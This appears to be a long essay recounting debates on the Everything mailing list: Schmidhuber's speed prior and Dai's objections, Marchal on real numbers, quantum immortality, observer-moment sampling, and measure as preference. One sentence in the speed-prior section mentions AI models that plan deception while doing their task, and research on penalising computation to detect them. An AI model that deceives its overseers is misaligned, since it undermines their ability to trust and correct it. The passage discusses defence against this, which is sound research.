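In his next message, on 19 December, Dai asked in what sense FAST is the most efficient way to compute everything, since he couldn't find a formal definition. He proposed an alternative that in phase i executes 2^i instructions of every program up to 2^i bits long. He also pointed out that running times depend on the type of computer. A quantum computer, for example, produces some strings much faster than a classical one.

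He then imagined a computer that can duplicate itself and run two programs in parallel. Each copy can also duplicate itself, and another instruction joins the copies' outputs. Whenever a program needs an input bit, the computer splits, and one copy continues with a 0 and the other with a 1. Because no program waits for another, phase i of the alternative takes only 2^i units of time. Dai called the procedure on this machine FASTER.

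FAST needs up to about two million instructions to finish a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps. FASTER finishes it in phase 10, which takes 1,024 units of time on the duplicating computer. On an ordinary computer, the same phase could take more than 2^1000 instructions, because it includes every program up to 1,024 bits long.

Dai said that a speed prior based on FASTER would satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate on this machine without implying that apparent randomness is pseudorandom. The calculation supports him. A program of length l that takes t steps first finishes in phase log₂ t, whatever its length, so its weight is about 2^-l/t. Each random bit now reduces the weight by a factor of 2. In the example, X has 2^100 times the weight of Y with its generator, regardless of the number of noise bits.

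This is, up to a constant factor, the same prior that Filan and colleagues proposed in 2016 as a variant of Schmidhuber's. They derived it by penalising the Levin complexity of each program directly. They prove that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t, essentially as the postulate requires when the programs run in parallel. On an ordinary computer, the variant fails the postulate if one counts the time FAST needs to compute everything, because the random n-bit strings would have a total weight of about 1/n instead of the permitted 2^-n or so. So the postulate does lead to a pseudorandom universe, but only if the computer running it lacks unlimited parallelism.

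Schmidhuber replied on 20 December that FAST computes each bit of each universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe, apart from a constant factor, and that Dai's alternative does not. He compared the duplicating computer to the "infinitely accelerating computer" the list had discussed earlier. He wrote that the paper assumes no machines more powerful than general Turing machines and that quantum physics doesn't require any. Duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets, which he rejected because he saw no evidence that we need them to explain the world.

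This answers the question about efficiency on an ordinary computer, where the alternative is hopelessly slow, but not the question about other computers. An infinitely accelerating computer could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time and so solve the halting problem. A duplicating computer can't do that, because after t steps it has at most 2^t copies, and an ordinary Turing machine can imitate them all given enough time. The uncountable set appears only if one treats an endless run as finished, and Dai's comparison of X and Y doesn't depend on that.

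Schmidhuber's remark about quantum physics has a similar gap, because it shows only that an ordinary machine can compute whatever a quantum computer can, and Dai asked about speed. The invariance theorem doesn't help either, since it limits only differences in program length. In the paper, Schmidhuber says that running GUESS on a different machine wouldn't essentially change the distribution. This is a fair approximation for machines that simulate each other without much delay, because a moderate slowdown moves the crossing between X and Y by only a few bits. It fails for the duplicating computer, which removes the crossing.

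Schmidhuber's assumptions allow such a computer, even though nobody could build one in our universe, where the copies would double at every split while the space that light can reach grows only with the cube of the time. The computer in question runs our universe from outside, and Schmidhuber allows its "Great Programmer" resources "perhaps beyond those possible in our own universe", limited only by what is computable. Everett's many worlds even look somewhat like a duplicating computer, since all the branches exist together and none waits for the others. To get a pseudorandom universe from the postulate, one has to assume something about hardware outside our universe, about which we have no evidence.

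### Marchal and the real numbers

Schmidhuber's rejection of uncountable sets led to a longer quarrel with Marchal in early 2001. Marchal had written that a dovetailer generates all the real numbers, of which there are uncountably many. Schmidhuber called this nonsense because, he argued, the dovetailer's outputs and steps are countable.

On 27 January, Marchal used a simple program to explain what he meant. It prints 0.0 and 0.1, then the four binary fractions with two digits, then the eight with three digits, and so on forever. The output contains all the finite beginnings of every real number between 0 and 1, and Marchal called this generating the number. He agreed that the program doesn't list the real numbers one by one.

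Marchal cared about the point because it affects what an observer should expect. Suppose that a machine scans you in Brussels, destroys you, and rebuilds you in both Washington and Moscow. If you can survive as a computation, you survive this, but you can't predict which city you will see. Marchal argued that the odds can't depend on how long the rebuilding takes, because you wouldn't notice the delay. A dovetailer rebuilds your current state again and again, after various delays, so your uncertainty covers all of these occasions. Since the dovetailer runs forever, Marchal wanted to spread the probability over the uncountably many infinite histories that pass through your state. He admitted that he was very far from finding the right measure on them.

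Schmidhuber restated his position on 8 February in *Algorithmic TOEs vs Nonalgorithmic TOEs* (2001), where TOE stands for "theory of everything". He argued that a book can completely describe an algorithmic theory, but not a theory that needs a continuum of futures. He agreed with those who hold that things nobody can describe do not exist, which for him included most real numbers. He also cited the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, by which any first-order theory with an uncountable model also has a countable one.

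Marchal replied on 15 February by supposing that Schmidhuber went through the duplication 16 times. This would produce 65,536 Schmidhubers, each with a sequence of W's and M's on his T-shirt. Marchal said that one of them would find the first binary digits of π there, but most would conclude that their sequence was not computable. Schmidhuber answered on 20 February that any past is finite, so such a sequence can be incompressible but never uncomputable. A dovetailer generates only the finite beginnings of real numbers.

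Schmidhuber was right on that point, and Marchal had already conceded most of it. But the point hardly matters for predictions, because the probabilities of the finite beginnings of infinite sequences completely determine a probability measure on those sequences. Both men could therefore use the same measure and make the same forecasts about the next duplication.

Their disagreement about delays matters more, because the speed prior gives less weight to a history that takes longer to compute, even though nobody inside it can notice. If Marchal is right that unnoticed delays never matter, the speed prior is wrong. Schmidhuber objected that the probabilities of possible futures may well depend on time or place, in which case your uncertainty about where you will find yourself depends on them too. This is a good reply, since the universal prior also depends on something you can't notice, the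 length of your universe's program. But it shows only that computing time could matter. Schmidhuber's reason for thinking it does is still that whoever computes us has limited resources, which Dai had already questioned.

### The revised paper and later work on the speed prior

In his reply of 20 December, Schmidhuber also announced version 2.0 of the paper. Version 1.0, dated 30 November, had 55 pages and 71 references. Version 2.0 had 50 pages and 100 references, and Schmidhuber said he had added references and made the paper more readable. Both versions have ten theorems.

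The list may have prompted a few of the changes. Version 1 thanks the list's posters and authors, citing Tegmark, Marchal, Mallah, Bostrom and Standish among others. Version 2 also cites Standish's paper on Occam's razor in its discussion of earlier work. The section on FAST changed its title from "The Fastest Way of Computing Everything" to "FAST: The Most Efficient Way of Computing Everything". Dai had just asked in what sense it was the most efficient, but version 1 already used that phrase in the postulate, so this may be a coincidence.

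Dai's objections had no clear effect on version 2 of the paper. In it, Schmidhuber keeps the postulate and still predicts that all apparently random events follow hidden patterns. The only entry under Dai's name in the bibliography is the list's archive. Schmidhuber credits the section on computing time to his brother Christof, a physicist, who had complained in 1997 about the lack of any discussion of time in the earlier paper.

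*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002), presented at a conference on computational learning theory, offered the speed prior, S, as a way to compute near-optimal predictions. Filan and colleagues later found that S makes only about log n errors in predicting n bits of a sequence that a program computes in polynomial time. They could not prove a useful limit on its errors for random sequences, and they suspect that S does worse there than their variant because S squares the probability of each random string, as Dai had noticed. Calculating S takes exponential time in general. More recently, AI safety researchers have considered penalising computation during training to avoid deceptive models, since a model that plans a deception as well as doing its task should need more computation. But the fastest way to solve many different tasks may be to search for simple programs, and the programs found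 this way could still be deceptive. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares the chance of finding a still shorter description of some data under several priors. Under the speed prior that chance is close to zero, which makes it the most "conservative" of the priors compared.

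## Quantum suicide and what measure means for an observer

Every copy survives in Marchal's duplications, but since 1998 the list had also been arguing about cases in which some copies die. The copies in these cases come from Everett's many-worlds theory, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world. Quantum suicide is a thought experiment in which such an event kills the observer in some branches but not in others. Quantum immortality, or QTI on the list, is the claim that an observer in a branching world should always expect to find themselves alive. Even if this were true, the observer would die in the other branches and leave people behind there.

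### The argument for quantum immortality

James Higgo, a member in London, took the thought experiment from Tegmark and proposed to build a theory on it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Every outcome that quantum theory allows happens in some branch.
2. In at least one branch there is a survivor who remembers being the observer and counts as their continuation.
3. Death comes before the observer can notice which branch they are in, and the dead experience nothing.
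4. What the observer should expect depends only on the branches in which they will experience something, so they should rescale the weights of those branches to add up to 1.

The observer should therefore be certain of surviving, however unlikely survival looks to a bystander. The argument for immortality also assumes that every threat to life leaves a survivor in some branch.

Higgo (1998), in *Quantum Theory of Immortality*, called his premises contentious and was most tentative about extending the thought experiment to all dangers. His example shows why that extension is doubtful. A calcium ion in a motorcyclist's brain determines whether he overtakes a car on a dangerous road, and overtaking would be fatal. Higgo concluded that the rider is certain to find he has decided to stay behind. But the rider who pulls out lives for some seconds after the branching and knows what he has decided,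 so even by Higgo's reasoning he may well find himself overtaking and need another lucky event to survive. Old age fits the premises even less well. Tegmark, as Mallah quoted him in 2009, expected his awareness to fade gradually as his brain cells gave out.

On 18 January 2000 George Levy defended the rescaling as a change of viewpoint. He imagined a flight to Los Angeles with a 0.001 chance of a crash and a 0.001 chance of a hijacking to Havana. For an outsider, the chance that the passenger reaches Los Angeles is 0.998001. For the passenger, Levy set the chance of a crash to zero, which raises the chance of reaching Los Angeles to 0.999. He thought experiment would confirm both figures, since a scientist who repeats Schrödinger's experiment sees about half the cats die, while a cat that repeats it sees itself survive every time.

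A surviving cat in a single, unbranching world would have the same perfect record, because dead cats keep no records. Levy's figures for the passenger are ordinary probabilities conditional on no crash. They are no reason for the passenger to ignore the risk of a crash when deciding whether to fly.

### Copies and loss of measure

Mallah answered Higgo's proposal on the day it appeared, 16 November 1998. He wrote that some copies of you survive, but the total measure of all your copies is multiplied by exactly your chance of survival as ordinarily calculated. For practical purposes, he argued, it is as if there were 100 copies of you and someone killed 50, so you are 50% likely to die.

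Finney replied within hours that if the 100 copies are identical, you are still alive, because there was only ever one consciousness, running in 100 brains. He imagined a conscious program running in lockstep on 100 computers, with wires joining each point in each circuit to the same point in all the others. He argued that this is one computer with a lot of redundancy, so removing half of it makes no difference to the program. He then imagined raising the resistance of the wires until the computers were effectively separate. Anyone who thinks the program loses something when half the hardware is removed, but only if the computers are separate, has to name the resistance at which one consciousness becomes many. Finney thought no such threshold was reasonable.

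This is a good argument that the survivor would feel nothing. But Mallah's claim was about how much of the observer's experience continues, and that amount could fall without anyone feeling it.

By June 1999 Finney was taking the loss more seriously. Dai had suggested that evolution used pain to make us avoid death because that was easier than making us keep track of our measure. Dai saw no good reason for ignoring one's measure, but did not say that one should care about it. Finney added that minds persuaded by the quantum suicide argument are like genes that no longer reproduce, and soon become rare. This explains why most minds would care about their measure, but it doesn't give anyone who doesn't care a reason to start. Finney also said that if measure matters, we seem obliged to increase it, perhaps by recording our thoughts in enough detail for a future technology to replay them.

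### Absolute and relative self-sampling

Nick Bostrom brought the self-sampling assumption to the list on 13 April 1999. Under this assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from the set of all observers. In an unsigned message of 18 May 1999, someone proposed sampling "observer-instants" instead, because anyone who uses the word "observer" already assumes that you are the same person today as yesterday. The list's usual term became "observer-moment", meaning a momentary experience treated as the thing that has measure.

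By late August 1999 list members were using separate names for two versions of the self-sampling assumption. The absolute version (ASSA) treats your present moment as a draw from all observer-moments, in proportion to their measure. The relative version (RSSA) treats your next moment as a draw from the possible continuations of your present one. Mallah said he used the names only because others insisted, and that the absolute version was a tautology and the relative one an error. By July 2000 he was writing to Bostrom of "two long-opposed camps", one correct and the other "idiotic".

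The two rules can give very different probabilities. Suppose an observer faces ten rounds, each with a 50% chance of survival, and count one observer-moment before the first round and one after each. Their measures are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1024, which add up to 2047/1024. If you draw one of the eleven moments with probability proportional to its measure, the chance of drawing the last is 1 in 2,047. But if an observer who has survived nine rounds counts only continuations, the probability of surviving the tenth is 1.

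These figures are compatible because the first is the chance of being at a certain place in the sequence, and the second is the chance of reaching the next place given that there is one. Standish made a similar point on 4 July 2000, writing that the two rules address different questions and that arguments arise when people pose the questions incorrectly. A bystander's figure for the tenth round is 1/2, which is also the ratio between the measures of the last two moments. Someone who reasons relatively could accept that figure by treating death as a possible outcome. The rescaling turns 1/2 into certainty, but relative self-sampling doesn't by itself require that step.

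### Why are we not very old?

Mallah also argued that if we were immortal, a typical observer-moment would be very old, and ours are not. This argument was at the centre of his exchange with Standish in May 2000. On 30 April 1999 he had written that if many worlds implied immortality for the average observer, our ordinary ages would disprove many worlds. He didn't think it did, because the measure of very old observers is tiny and the fraction of observers who live that long is the same as in a single infinite universe.

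The argument works against a version of quantum immortality in which an observer's measure never falls. Each year of an endless life would then have the same measure as this one. Even in a life of a million years, the chance of being in the first century would be 1 in 10,000. If measure does fall with each death, as in the ten rounds, moments at very old ages have little measure, and being 35 is unsurprising.

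On 16 May 2000 Standish replied that the argument wrongly assumes observer-moments are sampled independently. "I am the age I am because I have a history" of more than thirty years of such moments, he wrote, and in twenty years he would be able to say fifty. Someone who will live to 80 and someone who will live for a million years both turn 35 once. Their age is evidence about their lifespan only if we meet them at a random time in their lives. Mallah's argument therefore requires the present moment to be like a random time, which Standish denies.

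Standish's reply rebuts the argument from age, but it doesn't support immortality. Even if there were only one world, people's ages would depend on their history, and they would still die.

Mallah and Standish had already argued about a case with two people. On 25 October 1999 Mallah imagined that he and Joe Schmoe, whose ages follow the same distribution, could each see both ages. He would then be as likely to see that he was very old as to see that Joe was. Standish answered the next day that nothing guarantees this symmetry if the only condition is "being Jack Mallah". That is true, because Jack may outlive Joe and go on observing his own age. But Mallah had also required both men to be alive and looking, a condition that restores the symmetry and that Standish had dropped as irrelevant.

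In the May exchange Standish also asked why, if moments are random draws, he wasn't a baby in its first six months, since infant experiences are probably the simplest and hence the most probable. Mallah doubted that the difference in complexity mattered, and added that babies don't use the internet, so they wouldn't be on a mailing list. Standish wondered whether understanding the anthropic principle took a PhD, which would rule out everyone under about twenty. When Mallah published a paper against quantum immortality in 2009, Standish (2009) repeated that its reasoning predicts we should be newborn. Mallah gave a better answer this time. He argued that a person's experiences diverge with age, so each one has less measure, but there are correspondingly more of them, and their total measure falls only through death. On that count, the first six months are less than 1% of an eighty-year life.

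In his paper, Mallah also argues against the idea that measure never falls. Quantum theory gives any arrangement of particles a slight amplitude, so brains formed by chance exist in a few branches even shortly after the Big Bang. Nearly all of them have experiences very unlike ours. If a person's measure couldn't fall however unlikely their survival, these brains would always outweigh evolved ones, and we should expect to be among them. Quentin Anciaux objected that this presupposes an absolute measure over all moments. But Standish's own version needs something close to such a measure. He wrote on 10 June 2005 that under relative self-sampling, only the birth moment is drawn from an absolute measure, and brains formed by chance would then dominate the births.

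Absolute self-sampling also has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom raised with Mallah in the summer of 2000. In the example, Adam and Eve are the only people, and they will have billions of descendants unless a wounded deer turns up, which normally happens on 1% of days. If there are going to be ten billion people, Adam's chance of being one of the first two is 1 in 5 billion. If the deer comes, that chance is 1. Adam should therefore be almost sure that the deer is coming. On 1 August Mallah accepted this for a world known to be the only one, and said the result seemed paradoxical only because the case is so unusual. He argued that if there are many worlds, Adam exists both in branches with the deer and in branches without it, and the laws of nature fix their weights, so Adam should again give the deer a probability of 1%. Bostrom found it unsatisfactory to escape the paradox by supposing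 that many worlds happens to be true.

Jesse Mazer tried to keep both rules. On 1 February 2004 he described the absolute measure as a probability of being and the relative measure as a probability of becoming, and proposed that each determines the other. A moment has a high absolute measure if many other high-measure moments lead to it, much as Google ranks a page highly if highly ranked pages link to it. Mazer had no equations yet, because he lacked a theory of consciousness to supply the links between moments, but he hoped the equations would have a unique solution. Thisell had a similar hope for his network of machines, but that hope fails for the set of all computers.

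### Marchal's prisoner

Finney's view that identical copies count as one came up again in September 2000, in a thread called "Measure of the prisoner". Saibal Mitra attributed a similar view to Marchal and tried to show that it leads to absurd predictions. In his example, a computer repeatedly simulates your whole life beside an experiment that looks for proton decay, an event so rare that nobody has seen it. You hear about the experiment only if it succeeds. All the lives without news are identical, so they count once. The lives with news all differ, because the news can come at any moment.

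If there are a million runs and one in a thousand brings news of a decay, then counting identical lives only once leaves about 1,000 different lives with news and one without. Your chance of hearing of a decay is then about 99.9%. Counting every run would make it 0.1%.

Marchal replied on 30 September that one could just as well freeze him and wake him when the proton had decayed. He was "neutral or ignorant" about how to count identical simulations, and was sure only that different continuations count after lives diverge. The freezing comparison doesn't remove the difficulty, because a frozen person has no experiences to compare with the later ones, while Mitra's subject lives through every run. Mitra's case is a strong reason against counting identical copies only once. Counting them that way would also make the quantum weights of branches irrelevant.

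Marchal wanted to avoid intuitions of this kind and derive the probabilities from logic. He represented an observer's certainty of p by "p is provable and p is consistent", where consistent means that the observer can't prove the opposite. In the usual models of provability logic, p is provable in a state if it holds in every next state, so everything is provable in a state that has no next state. The consistency condition requires at least one next state to exist. The formula therefore excludes death from the start, as the rescaling does. In that message, Marchal said only that he hoped to recover quantum probabilities from it.

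### From universes to observers

The rescaling doesn't depend on quantum theory. By 13 May 1999 Marchal had asked Mallah to agree that we are immortal if we can survive as computations and a real dovetailer somewhere runs every program. Mallah had refused because he considered it the same issue.

Schmidhuber's theory contains such a machine, with a program for each branch, but his speed prior, S, gives infinite futures a total measure of zero. Every finite continuation still has a program and therefore some positive weight, so this doesn't by itself refute immortality. An observer who rescaled the measure at each step to count only surviving branches would be certain of surviving every step, even as the total measure of those branches shrank towards zero. A prior on universes doesn't determine whether the observer should rescale.

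It also doesn't specify where in a universe you are. To include that, Hutter's 2009 paper adds the number of bits needed to locate the observer to the length of the universe's program, much as Dai's repair for the dovetailer did. A universe with a 1,000-bit program in which finding you takes another 300 bits does worse than one with a 1,200-bit program in which finding you takes 50, because its total is 1,300 bits rather than 1,250.

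For the ten rounds, this seems to favour Mallah, because listing the outcomes that lead to the survivor takes one bit per round, so each round halves the survivor's weight. But a description can instead specify a search for the branch in which the observer is still alive. If that takes 1,000 bits, plus a few more to state the number of rounds, it is shorter than the list once there are more than about a thousand rounds. The survivor's weight is minute by then, but it no longer halves with each round. An observer's weight can therefore differ from the quantum probability, and it does so in the long runs of survival that matter for immortality.

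### Measure as preference

Bostrom, whom Mallah quoted on 1 August 2000, treated survival more simply. In his view, if many worlds is true, wanting something to happen means wanting the branches in which it happens to have a high amplitude. Once we reinterpret our wants this way, we can carry on as before, and someone who wants to live has the usual reasons to avoid danger. Bostrom took the branches' weights as given, but Dai soon questioned them.

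Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagined that only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. They are identical until an experiment gives result "a" in A and "b" in B. A $10 bet on "a" at even odds is worth $8 when the outcomes are weighted by measure. But someone who cares only about what happens in B would refuse the bet, and Dai could find no mistake in their reasoning. He proposed that all possible universes exist but have no objective measure. On this view, measure is how much one cares about each universe, and the choice is arbitrary.

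Finney objected that measure has to be tied to experience. He argued that you will probably find yourself in A and can't choose your reality. If someone ran one simulated world nine times as often as another, its inhabitants could plausibly expect to be in that one, but merely labeling that world "0.9" would have no effect. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and asked why those runs should make them care nine times as much about that world. He also denied that we should care only about what we experience, since people write wills.

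Dai applied this to his dispute with Schmidhuber. He asked why anyone should care about universes in proportion to the speed prior, even if a Great Programmer were running FAST. He argued that people who did would have to act as if large-scale quantum computing were impossible. In January 2002 he added that even if they saw a quantum computer working, they would act as if they had hallucinated it, because they would care more about the universes in which it was a hallucination. Dai saw no reason to care less about universes that are slow to compute.

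List members had wanted measure to explain why nobody sees white rabbits, but it can't do that if it is only a preference. Deciding not to care about universes with white rabbits gives a person no reason to expect not to see one. Finney was right that the theory then predicts nothing. Dai answered that a prediction is meaningless without a decision theory that specifies how to use it.

In September 2007 Dai supported that answer with a game in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai 2007), where he gave up a position that combined the universal prior with absolute self-sampling. You are a simulated person, and someone throws a fair ten-sided die. If it shows 0, the thrower makes 90 identical copies of you. You must then guess whether it shows 0, and if you are right, the thrower will support your family. Absolute self-sampling gives a 91% chance that the die shows 0, because it does so for 91 of the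 100 possible copies of you. Yet guessing "no" helps your family in nine cases out of ten, so Dai would guess "no".

Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that the conflict arises because the family isn't copied. If each copy received a reward, guessing "yes" would give an average of 9.1 rewards per throw and guessing "no" only 0.9. Finney noted that if the copies lived apart for a few days, you would find it compelling to think you were in the larger group, yet you would still guess "no" for your family's sake. He took this as a flaw in the thought experiment. Dai took it as confirmation that the probability was useless here, and preferred to weigh outcomes directly. In this game, knowing where you probably are isn't enough to decide what to do, but that doesn't mean the question of where you are has no answer.

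The same distinction applies to quantum suicide. Levy noted in December 2001 that a person who considers only their own continuation reaches the opposite conclusion from one who considers their family. The family suffers a real loss in every branch where the observer dies, whatever the observer can expect to experience.

### The recent debate among philosophers

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* returns to the dispute among current supporters of many worlds. Tegmark accepts that one should expect to survive the thought experiment. Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace hold that our situation is like that of an observer in a single world governed by chance. To simplify the question, the paper considers only cases in which death follows the branching instantly, such as a sudden collapse of the vacuum, which excludes Higgo's motorcyclist and old age.

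Philosophers disagree about whether survivors would have evidence for many worlds. After ten rounds, a lone observer in a single world has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being alive, while many worlds guarantees that somebody is. Papineau replies that the survivor has learned "I survived", which is more specific than "somebody survived" and no more likely if there are many worlds. The paper compares this with a familiar objection to explaining the fine-tuning of physical constants by a multiverse, namely that other universes don't make *this* one any more likely to permit life. Carroll, Papineau and Wallace have all shown sympathy for multiverse explanations of fine-tuning, so the comparison puts them in a difficult position.

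The paper also argues that Papineau needs a deep fact about which future person is "I". Many supporters of many worlds reject such facts and hold that there are only momentary stages of persons, linked by memory and character. After the event, "I" can then refer only to the survivor, and "I survived" adds nothing to "the survivor survived". Mallah's 1999 comparison doesn't depend on any view of personal identity. A single infinite universe would also contain survivors, in the same proportion, so surviving isn't evidence for many worlds over such a universe. At most, it could be evidence for a large reality over a small one.

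The other issue is what to expect beforehand. The paper concludes that those who reject quantum immortality must accept deep facts about identity or objective facts about value, or else concede that the question has no objective answer. It then favors expecting to survive because that is psychologically easier. But if only momentary stages exist, no fact makes the survivor the person you are certain to become, so the rescaling is also unjustified. The remaining question is how much to care about each branch, including those in which you die and other people live on.
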